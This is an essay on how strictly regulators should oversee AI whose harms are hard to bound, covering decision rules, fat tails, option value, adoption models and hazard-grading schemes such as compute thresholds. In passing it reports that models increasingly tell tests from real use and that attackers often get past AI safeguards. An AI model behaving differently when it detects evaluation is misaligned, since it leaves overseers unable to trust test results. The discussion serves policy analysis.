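# How strictly to oversee AI when its consequences are hard to bound

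## What makes consequences hard to bound, and what makes oversight stringent

Governments use safety regulation to decide what the makers of a hazardous product must do before and after they sell it. Most of it starts from a worst case that engineers already know. A kettle can scald its owner or start a kitchen fire, and a falling lift can kill about as many people as it can carry. Both have failed often enough over generations that insurers price the failures from their own records, and officials drafting rules for lifts know what the rules have to prevent.

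When a developer releases a general-purpose AI model, nobody can defend an upper limit on the harm that could follow, or a probability for it. A single model handles a wide range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing computer code, and people will find uses for it that the developer never considered. The harm from some attacks on computer networks and some releases of engineered pathogens is also hard to bound. A regulator still has to decide how strict to be about such harms, usually before better information arrives.

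### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Most later writing depends on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. An insurer who covers ten thousand lifts can pool the risk and treat accidents as a fairly steady yearly cost, but an insurer who covers one unprecedented event cannot. Whether AI will help computer attackers more than defenders is uncertain in Knight's sense. Anyone can name the possible answers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) could not say which was more likely.

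Ignorance goes a step further. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, sorts states of knowledge by two questions: whether people know the likelihoods, and whether they know the possible outcomes. Ignorance is the state in which they know neither. His examples include the depletion of the ozone layer and BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people. Regulators had not merely put the odds of these too low. The mechanism itself came as a surprise, so there was nothing to put odds on. (Stirling has a fourth state, ambiguity, in which people disagree about what counts as harm or how to weigh it, even for events that have already happened.)

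Economists who study financial crises draw a similar distinction. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) point out that markets cannot price an event that nobody knows to price. They also argue that the set of possible events changes in a system whose members keep adapting to one another.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Dark Speculation* that nearly all of this applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They compare AI with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is and how serious it is, but not how often it occurs at a given dose. With frontier AI, analysts have neither a list of the possible harms nor the odds of each. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) takes a similar view and adds that what officials discuss as "risk" regulation is often regulation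 of uncertainty.

That claim is right about the extremes but too broad for the cases in between. Fraudsters already use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for scams and fake intimate images. These harms are well documented, though data on how common they are remain limited. One model can therefore present ordinary risk in one use, uncertainty in another and ignorance in a third. Deep uncertainty usually refers to the harder part of that range, where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the outcomes.

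### Unintended and second-order effects

An unintended effect is any result that the person acting did not aim at. It can be direct, as when a painkiller harms the liver through chemistry, without any further human decision. A second-order effect happens through other people's responses. Econlib's economics encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences* gives an example from oil shipping. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, many coastal American states placed unlimited liability on tanker operators. Royal Dutch/Shell, which had a fleet of 46 tankers, responded by chartering other owners' ships for its American deliveries. Oil specialists feared that other careful shippers would leave too, and that operators with leaky ships and doubtful insurance would take over the trade.

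The article presents that as a fear and gives no count of later spills. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a safety rule set it off. Regulators who worry about a technology's second-order effects also have to consider those of their own rules.

Unintended effects can be foreseen. In a 1936 analysis summarised in the same article, the sociologist Robert Merton listed ignorance and error among their sources, but also cases where people want a result so badly that they choose to disregard its other effects.

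### Why the bound fails

The worst event on record is an unreliable bound on future losses when those losses are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the average. Carpenter and colleagues call the belief that nothing worse than the past can happen the "Lucretius problem". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes AI harms as fat-tailed and adds that the samples are sparse, so good average performance can hide a rare and severe failure. Harms are even harder to bound when failures are correlated, because Knight's remedy of pooling cases works for things that fail separately, such as kettles, but not for a flawed program that a million firms run at once.

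Adversaries also make consequences hard to bound, because they study a safeguard and change their methods. A failure rate measured last year may not hold against this year's attackers, whereas metal fatigue follows the same physics every year. *Epistemic Norms* singles out adaptive adversaries as the feature that high-reliability engineering largely does not face. In tests described in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past AI safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The report's 2026 edition notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which leaves testers less sure what a pass means.

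Consequences are also harder to bound when a model can't be withdrawn. Makers of most products can limit the harm by withdrawing them once injuries appear. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. Users can also strip out the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors it. At the end of 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a capability that one company offers only to screened users may soon be available in a model anyone can download.

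The last difficulty is that nobody can list all the uses of a model. Unlike a lift, which only goes up and down, a model that designs molecules will design whatever its user asks for. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which one such model, MegaSyn, produced a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. Harm may come from a use that testers did not think to check.

These difficulties apply to different degrees in the three cases. Cyber has all of them, though defenders can repair a flaw once they find it, which shortens the life of any single attack. Tail risk and copying are worst in biology, because a pathogen can spread from person to person and nobody can recall it, but the range of uses is narrower and an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Generative AI has the widest range of uses, but whether anyone can recall it depends on how the developer released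 it, because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

Consequences can be hard to bound without being unlimited, and regulators should not treat the two as the same. Carpenter and colleagues want analysts to write detailed disaster scenarios and insurers to quantify them, partly because this can lower estimates as well as raise them. A vaguely described catastrophe often looks less likely once someone spells out each step.

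### What makes oversight stringent

The strictness of regulation has at least five dimensions. Coverage is who must follow the rules. Timing is whether the regulator acts before release, during use or after an injury. The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show safety or the regulator must show danger, and Stirling notes that the phrase covers several questions, including how strong the evidence must be and who pays for the analysis. Depth of checking ranges from reading a company's summary to repeating its tests. Sanctions are the penalties for breaking the rules.

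In practice, a regulator can be strict on one of these dimensions and not on another. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored American federal agencies on several measures, including how many restrictive terms their regulations contain and how heavily they have fined large companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 97th percentile for restrictions and the 48th for enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, was at the 96th and 100th. Counting words and fines is a crude method, as the paper acknowledges, and an agency that can shut a reactor may seldom need to fine its owner. Even so, the gap between the nuclear regulator's two scores shows that "as strict as nuclear" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify which kind of strictness to match.

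The usual instruments form a ladder:

| Rung | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report what the product is, how the firm tested it and what has gone wrong | The release goes ahead |
| Audit | Let an outsider check those statements | The release goes ahead, with the findings on record |
| Licensing | Obtain permission first, then keep to its conditions | No release |
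| Prohibition | Refrain altogether | No release, and no permission to apply for |

The biggest increase in stringency is from audit to licensing, because a developer that could otherwise proceed while the regulator was delayed or in doubt must now wait for approval. But licensing is not always more demanding than the forms of oversight below it. A disclosure duty with thorough checks and ruinous penalties can constrain a company more than a licence that an understaffed office grants to every applicant.

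Deep uncertainty also doesn't determine by itself how strict oversight should be. Stirling argues that the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection, gives a reason to intervene but leaves the strictness open. Critics often treat the principle as a demand for bans, but Stirling replies that labelling, monitoring, containment and licensing can all be precautionary. In early 2026, AI companies were mostly subject to the least strict forms of oversight. Twelve of them had published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their strongest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described most such efforts as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

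### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines as models

People who propose stricter oversight of AI tend to cite nuclear power, aviation and medicines. In all three, the public cannot judge the technology for itself, failures kill, and regulators demand evidence before the product reaches the public. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) attributes much of aviation's safety record to tightening rules and puts the odds of a fatal accident in the United States or the European Union at 1 in 29 million. Engines, navigation and training improved over the same decades, so the rules do not explain the whole record, but the figure is evidence against the claim that strict oversight destroys an industry.

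Anderson-Samways and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly picked precedents for AI oversight by intuition. Their own search across all federal agencies ranked the Environmental Protection Agency first overall. Most of the financial regulators near the top also ranked above the nuclear, drug and aviation agencies. Their interviewees noted that environmental regulators often handle highly uncertain or infrequent harms, such as those from pollutants that may cause cancer. Banking supervisors have long dealt with failures that spread from firm to firm.

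The first argument against comparing AI with reactors, airliners and medicines is that the products differ. Reactors and airliners have stable designs and are operated by trained staff at known sites, and a medicine has a fixed formula and a stated use. A developer can alter an AI model every month and offer it to anyone with an internet connection. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its potential for irreversible disasters, but stresses that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas a model spreads easily once its parameters are public.

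AI also lacks a failure record. Aviation has a one-in-a-billion standard for failures, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. It also finds that for some uses there is no accident history from which to derive one, and that existing AI standards deal almost entirely with process. This objection is weaker than it looks, because experts set the aviation figure by agreement rather than deriving it from data, and because regulation itself produces much of the record that AI lacks. Medicine, as Carpenter and colleagues recount, needed more than a century to build the vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make it possible to count drug injuries.

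Whether regulators will have time to learn from failures is the harder problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how American nuclear regulators revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Those who fear a catastrophic loss of control over AI expect no chance to revise the rules afterward. Others reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, so regulators can improve the rules after near misses, as nuclear regulators did. The disagreement depends on whether small failures resemble a catastrophic one closely enough for regulators to learn anything about it, which nobody has settled.

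In *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Smakman (2024) grant that AI is opaque and changeable and has "no perfect analogy". But they found that medicines and finance are also opaque, with rapid new products and a few powerful companies, and that regulators there acted despite these features.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison, covering 43 works. Scholars have drawn very different lessons from this history. Ord studied the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and concluded from its leaks that nobody should postpone AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will buy time. Boudreaux and colleagues looked at the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and warn that rivals will reject any scheme that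 locks in one country's lead. Sastry and colleagues would govern advanced chips somewhat as governments govern fissile material. Newer work draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below set thresholds, and Stein and colleagues favour a mix of private auditors and public oversight.

Critics of the nuclear analogy in the same literature answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, show what failed before, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. Hatz adds that people can also learn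 from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI.

That reply works for diplomacy and strategy. It is less useful to a domestic regulator who wants to borrow the regulatory methods themselves, and Hatz concedes that direct transfer needs a closer likeness than the other uses do. Each method therefore has to be tested separately. An accident rate based on decades of service will not carry over to a month-old model. Requiring the developer to produce the evidence needs no such history, and neither does defence in depth, which stacks independent layers of protection so that one failure or one bad estimate does not cause a disaster.

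## Decision rules when the worst case has no agreed limit

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release can start with expected value, the ordinary rule for decisions under risk, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a release brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss L if it is harmful, and p is the probability that it is harmful. The expected value of releasing is then (1 − p)B − pL, and the value of refusing is zero. Releasing is better only if p is below B/(B + L).

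### The release threshold at work

Suppose B is $10 billion, L is $1,000 billion and p is 2%. The threshold is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Since p is above the threshold, the regulator should refuse. Releasing at once has an expected value of 9.8 − 20, or −10.2 (in billions of dollars, like the figures that follow).

A test can change the decision. Suppose that it catches 80% of harmful systems, wrongly fails 5% of safe ones and causes a delay that loses 0.2, and that the regulator releases only a system that passes. Safe systems that pass add 0.98 × 0.95 × 10, or 9.31, and harmful systems that pass subtract 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 4. After subtracting the loss from delay, the plan is worth about +5.1. A pass lowers the chance that the system is harmful from 2% to about 0.43%, which is under the threshold. Wrongly failing safe systems loses only 0.49, far less than the 4 lost by releasing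 harmful ones. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when they set error rates for trials.

If L rises to $10,000 billion and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A system that has passed the test still has a 0.43% chance of being harmful, so the regulator should refuse it anyway, and the test was a waste of money. The test would have to catch more than 95% of harmful systems before a pass could justify release.

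The regulator allows the release if the loss L is below about $2.33 trillion and refuses it if L is higher. Two officials can therefore agree about the benefit, the chance of harm and the quality of the test, and still disagree about the release because one puts the loss at $1 trillion and the other at $10 trillion. Averaging their estimates gives $5.5 trillion, so the regulator refuses, as the official with the higher estimate wanted. The chance of harm is uncertain too, but it cannot exceed 100% and better tests can narrow the range, whereas nobody can put an upper limit on L.

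### Fat tails

An average over many possible values of L may not exist if the distribution has a fat tail. In the Pareto distribution, the standard example, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest loss and a measures how quickly large losses become rare. For a above 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1), which is 1.5 times the smallest loss when a = 3, twice when a = 2, and eleven times when a = 1.1.

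Once a falls to 1, the average is infinite. A loss ten times as large is then only ten times as rare, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does every tenfold band above them. When a is just above 1, a small error in estimating it changes the average greatly. If a is 1.3 instead of 1.1, the average drops from 11 times the smallest loss to about 4.3 times, and a short record of accidents cannot reliably distinguish the two values.

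*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) illustrates how hard it is to infer the chance of extreme outcomes from the chance of ordinary ones. Weitzman, a climate economist, fitted two curves to estimates of the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give an even chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of 10°C or more is 7 in 10 million under the thin-tailed normal curve and 1.4% under the fat-tailed Pareto curve, some 20,000 times higher. Weitzman called such curve-fitting little more than speculation, and argued that a casual choice between two respectable curves can decide the policy.

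### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem assumes that people are averse to risk, in the sense that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as they approach destitution. It also assumes that they do not know how widely future outcomes are spread and must estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and that no prior knowledge puts a cap on the damage.

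Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails, anyone who has to estimate its spread should make predictions from a Student's t-distribution. That distribution has fat tails because the spread might be larger than it has looked so far. As disasters get worse, their probability under this distribution falls more slowly than their importance grows, so the amount that people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit.

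Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap. Weitzman himself capped the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value people place on survival. In his example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it values survival at 1,000 times consumption per person, it should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. Studies of how much people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death suggest a multiple nearer 100, which gives 33% in the same formula, but nobody knows which multiple is right for a whole civilisation.

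Weitzman also asked whether the theorem, taken literally, would "freeze all progress", and admitted that he did not know how much caution it warrants. He wanted people to judge case by case how far existing knowledge thins the tail. Genetically modified crops worried him less than climate change because a vast number of gene combinations have already gone through natural selection. Asteroids also worried him less because astronomers know roughly how often large ones strike. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but did not assess them. Frontier AI seems closer to the climate case because neither a long record nor a settled theory rules out extreme outcomes.

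William Nordhaus, whose models shaped the standard economics of climate change, thought these premises too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argued that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. He also showed that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk, and that it does not hold if the uncertain quantity has a secure upper limit.

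Nordhaus estimated how fat real tails are from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second set of economic disasters. His estimates of the Pareto exponent ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

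This removes the infinity, at least for anyone who accepts that extinction is terrible but not infinitely bad. The historical evidence is less reassuring when applied to AI. Collapsing countries could still trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global disaster, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against treating past losses as an upper limit.

Regulators can also use Nordhaus's test of whether the best policy stops changing as the assumed worst case gets worse. An engineer deciding how far to keep buildings from an earthquake fault, for example, can plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then a thousand, then ten thousand. In many cases the safe distance soon stops changing, but if it keeps growing, there is no best policy. In the worked example, the best policy settles on refusal as L rises. Regulators should also count the tail risk only to the extent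 that their decision affects it. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, refusing one company's release may remove very little of the danger.

### Precaution and maximin

A regulator who cannot estimate L or p may prefer a rule that needs neither, and the precautionary principle can look like one. Its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations adopted a strong form in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Environmental advocates who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 added that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

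The maximin rule is more exact. The regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst result of releasing is −1,000 and the worst result of refusing is zero, so the regulator refuses. The regulator doesn't need to know the probability of harm, or anything about L except that it is a loss. Unfortunately, the regulator would also refuse if the chance of harm were one in a billion and the benefit were $10 trillion.

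The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice, thought it reasonable only when people cannot rely on the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later applied these conditions to environmental precaution and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. With AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who hopes AI will help find a treatment for a fatal disease cares a great deal about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum.

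The main objection to strong precaution is that refusing a product can also cause harm, by leaving people exposed to a disease or another danger it might have prevented. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a regulator who took the strong principle literally would have to forbid refusal as well, and would be paralysed. He proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even when they cannot assign it a reliable probability, but should first weigh the costs of those measures and the new risks they would create. Sunstein accepts maximin when probabilities are unavailable, one worst case is much graver than the others, and avoiding it does not cost too much.

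The other objection is that a large enough possible loss can justify refusal even when its probability is tiny. With a benefit of $10 billion, a possible loss of $10 million billion is enough to make the regulator refuse at a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Anyone could then block any product by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel urges AI regulators to avoid it. He complains that many proposed AI rules lack evidence both that the problem exists and that the remedy would work.

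| Rule | How the regulator treats the risks of refusing | How the regulator treats a tiny chance of vast loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Counts them in full | Refuses once the loss is large enough |
| Weak precaution | Weighs them when judging whether a measure is cost-effective | May act, with no guidance on how strictly |
| Strong precaution | Ignores them, or must forbid refusal too | Refuses |
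| Sunstein's principle | Weighs them against the worst case | Acts if removing the danger is affordable |
| Maximin | Counts only the worst result of refusing | Refuses, however small the chance |

Sunstein's principle holds up best, though it needs Gardiner's condition to justify refusing a mugger who asks for a small sum. Applying both requires some of the estimates that precaution seemed to avoid, since an official has to judge whether a disaster is realistic and roughly what it would cost to prevent. That is still easier than assigning a number to p, let alone meeting a numerical safety goal. An official can ask whoever fears a disaster to set out the steps that would lead to it, as Carpenter and colleagues want analysts to do, and give little weight to an account without them.

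### The value of waiting

Overseers seldom have to choose between releasing a system now and refusing it forever. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of keeping a choice open when deciding whether to develop natural areas. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but the flooding is irreversible. If better information is coming, preserving the valley has extra value, now called option value, even for a risk-neutral society.

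The same reasoning can favor waiting even when a system meets the release threshold. If the benefit is still $10 billion and the loss $1,000 billion, but the chance of harm is only 0.5%, releasing the system at once has an expected value of $4.95 billion, so it meets the threshold. But if waiting a year costs $1 billion and will reveal for certain whether the system is harmful, waiting has an expected value of $9.95 billion minus $1 billion, or $8.95 billion, so the regulator should wait.

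Either of two changes to the example reverses this. If the company can withdraw a harmful system after a year, when it has done only a tenth of the damage, releasing at once is worth 9.45, which is better than waiting. If nobody learns anything during the year of waiting, the regulator loses 1 and gains nothing.

A regulator should be more cautious about an open-weight release than about a model that its developer can switch off. Even if officials cannot estimate the worst loss, they may be able to reduce it by letting a company offer a model from its own computers while postponing publication of the weights.

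Waiting can also do permanent harm. Weitzman observed that a buildup of greenhouse gases may prove irreversible and hugely expensive, but so may large investments in clean technology that turn out to be unnecessary. A medical system can still be released after a delay, but that won't help the patients who died in the meantime. Option value favours caution only when releasing a system closes off more options than waiting does, and when someone will actually revisit the decision as evidence arrives.

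### How fast to adopt AI

Economists have extended this reasoning from a single release to the spread of AI through an economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have many harmful uses. If it does, the damage grows with how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

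In their numerical example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so the belief drops to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first, slowly at first and faster later. Under this plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

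In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because rapid growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a short delay loses little by comparison. The result reverses when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. They assume a risk-neutral planner and damage with a fixed limit relative to output, so the argument does not need a fat tail and Nordhaus's objections to the dismal theorem do not undermine it. The figures of 40 and 60 years have much weaker support, because Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they stress how uncertain all their parameters are.

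Unregulated companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms do not bear would correct this. Where officials cannot set a different tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date can still be better than letting companies decide.

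All of this depends on evidence arriving with time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a disaster at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before it is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In his two-period model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the level of adoption, so waiting without using AI produces no evidence.

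The ability to reverse adoption favours speed, sometimes even when the first period has an expected loss. In the original worked example, with its 2% chance of a $1,000 billion loss, releasing the system loses $10.2 billion on average in the first period. The regulator then knows whether the system is harmful and can withdraw it if so, which makes each later period worth $9.8 billion on average. The expected total is −$0.4 billion over two periods and clearly positive over three. If the possible loss is $10,000 billion, it takes 20 further periods to recover the expected loss from the first. Learning through use therefore works well for moderate harms that people can undo, but poorly for harms with no agreed limit.

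Gans finds more mixed results when adoption is irreversible. A planner who is optimistic about AI should start more cautiously if there is a prospect of learning more. A pessimist who would otherwise adopt nothing may want to adopt a little to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

His case for learning by doing is most convincing for second-order effects. Laboratory tests can show what a system does directly, but not how millions of people will respond to it. For example, generative AI in schools could demotivate students by making assessment harder, or help them through personal tuition, and a short trial may not show which effect will eventually be larger. Economic Policy's own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

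By contrast, testers can examine at least part of the question of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid before its release, which is better than finding out from an attack. Both economic models can therefore apply to the same product. A regulator might hold back a dangerous capability until testers have studied it while letting schools and offices use the rest of the product.

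Restricted trials fall between laboratory testing and full release. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) derive a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first chooses between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, meaning a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator either releases the system to the public or withdraws it. In their model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each of them believes.

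A trial small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal much. If the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption, as Gans assumes, a trial at 1% of full scale has only a 1% chance of exposing a real harm.

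## Choosing which systems are covered and how strictly

No regulator can put every AI system through a restricted trial, and most systems would not be worth the effort. Nuclear safety officials have a similar problem, because they oversee both plutonium stores and the small radioactive sources used to calibrate radiation meters. They use a graded approach, in which facilities and products in higher hazard classes face stricter requirements. An operator measures a property of the facility, and the result determines its class and the duties that apply.

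### Nuclear hazard categories

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) applies to the department's own reactors, laboratories and weapons plants. An accident at a category 1 facility, usually a reactor with a thermal power of 20 megawatts or more, could do significant harm beyond the site. At a category 2 facility, the harm could reach other parts of the site, and at a category 3 facility it would stay close by. Less hazardous facilities are "below category 3".

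Engineers calculate the thresholds for categories 2 and 3 by working out how much of each radioactive isotope would have to be released to cause a given dose. For category 2, the dose is 1 rem, about a year and a half of an average American's radiation exposure, to someone just under 300 metres away. For category 3, it is 10 rem to someone 30 metres away.

Many facilities hold several isotopes, so the manager divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the ratios. A building with 60% of the category 3 threshold for one isotope and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, which puts it in category 3, although neither isotope would do so alone. The manager also checks whether the building holds enough fissile material for a chain reaction, and the higher of the two results applies.

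Operators in categories 1 to 3 must analyse possible accidents in writing and commit to controls, and category 2 requires more analysis than category 3. Operators below category 3 are exempt from these rules, so operators have a reason to make their inventories look small. The standard blocks the obvious ways of doing this. Operators must count the largest inventory a building will hold, even if it is half empty today. In the initial screening, they can count two buildings separately only if the buildings stand apart, share no ventilation or process piping, and a fire in one could not spread to the other. They may leave out sealed sources that have passed specified tests, such as those for heat and impact.

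The method doesn't require an estimate of how likely an accident is, so it would suit an AI regulator who has none. But it depends on physics that links grams of material to doses. Even with that physics, a different assumption about how quickly the lungs absorb a material can move a building into a lower category.

### Biosafety levels

Biologists grade pathogens without measuring a quantity. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish guidance with four levels of containment:

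| Level | Kind of agent | Example | Main containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches and basic hygiene |
| 2 | Causes disease of moderate severity | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| 3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in cabinets, inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
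| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or gas-tight cabinets in an isolated zone |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. A laboratory can run routine tests on blood containing HIV at level 2 but needs level 3 to grow the virus in large volumes. Scientists handle a close relative of a level 4 agent at level 4 until they have enough data to move it to another level. A rule like this is useful when consequences are hard to bound, because laboratories can follow it before anyone has the data.

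### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly sorted AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must test the model, secure it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

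Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This model falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's law.

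A training-compute threshold is the easiest trigger to administer. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and an official can check it against the bill for chips. The threshold also spares small companies, because 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

Compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models, since a model trained only on biological data may be dangerous far below either line. Developers can also stay below the lines by changing a model's design. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network for each token, so one with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both lines. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs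 of a large one. New York's legislature tried to address this in its 2025 bill by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later.

The more basic objection is that models now gain much of their ability after pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn from text. Developers train the model further, connect it to tools and let it reason for longer before it answers. Suppose tools and longer reasoning improve the sample model's performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model would then perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well over California's threshold, while its official count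 stayed at 3.6 × 10^25. California's total includes a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it reflects part of the gain. It excludes the compute customers use when they run the model.

Compute still works as a first screen for deciding which developers must do more tests, but it is a much weaker basis for exempting them from the rules. The Department of Energy can exempt a facility after a quick count of its hazardous material because a small amount can only do limited damage. Nobody has shown that a model with a small training run can only do limited damage.

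### Measured capability

A regulator can instead test for the dangerous ability itself, as companies already do under their own policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is capability thresholds, the points at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus that the policies should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyber threats.

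Capability is closest to what the regulator cares about, but measuring it takes the most resources. Testing requires specialists, time and access to the model, and full results come only after training, when the model can already be stolen. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leaders, reduces the burden by starting with general tests that need few resources and adding fuller tests for specific hazards only as a model nears the frontier.

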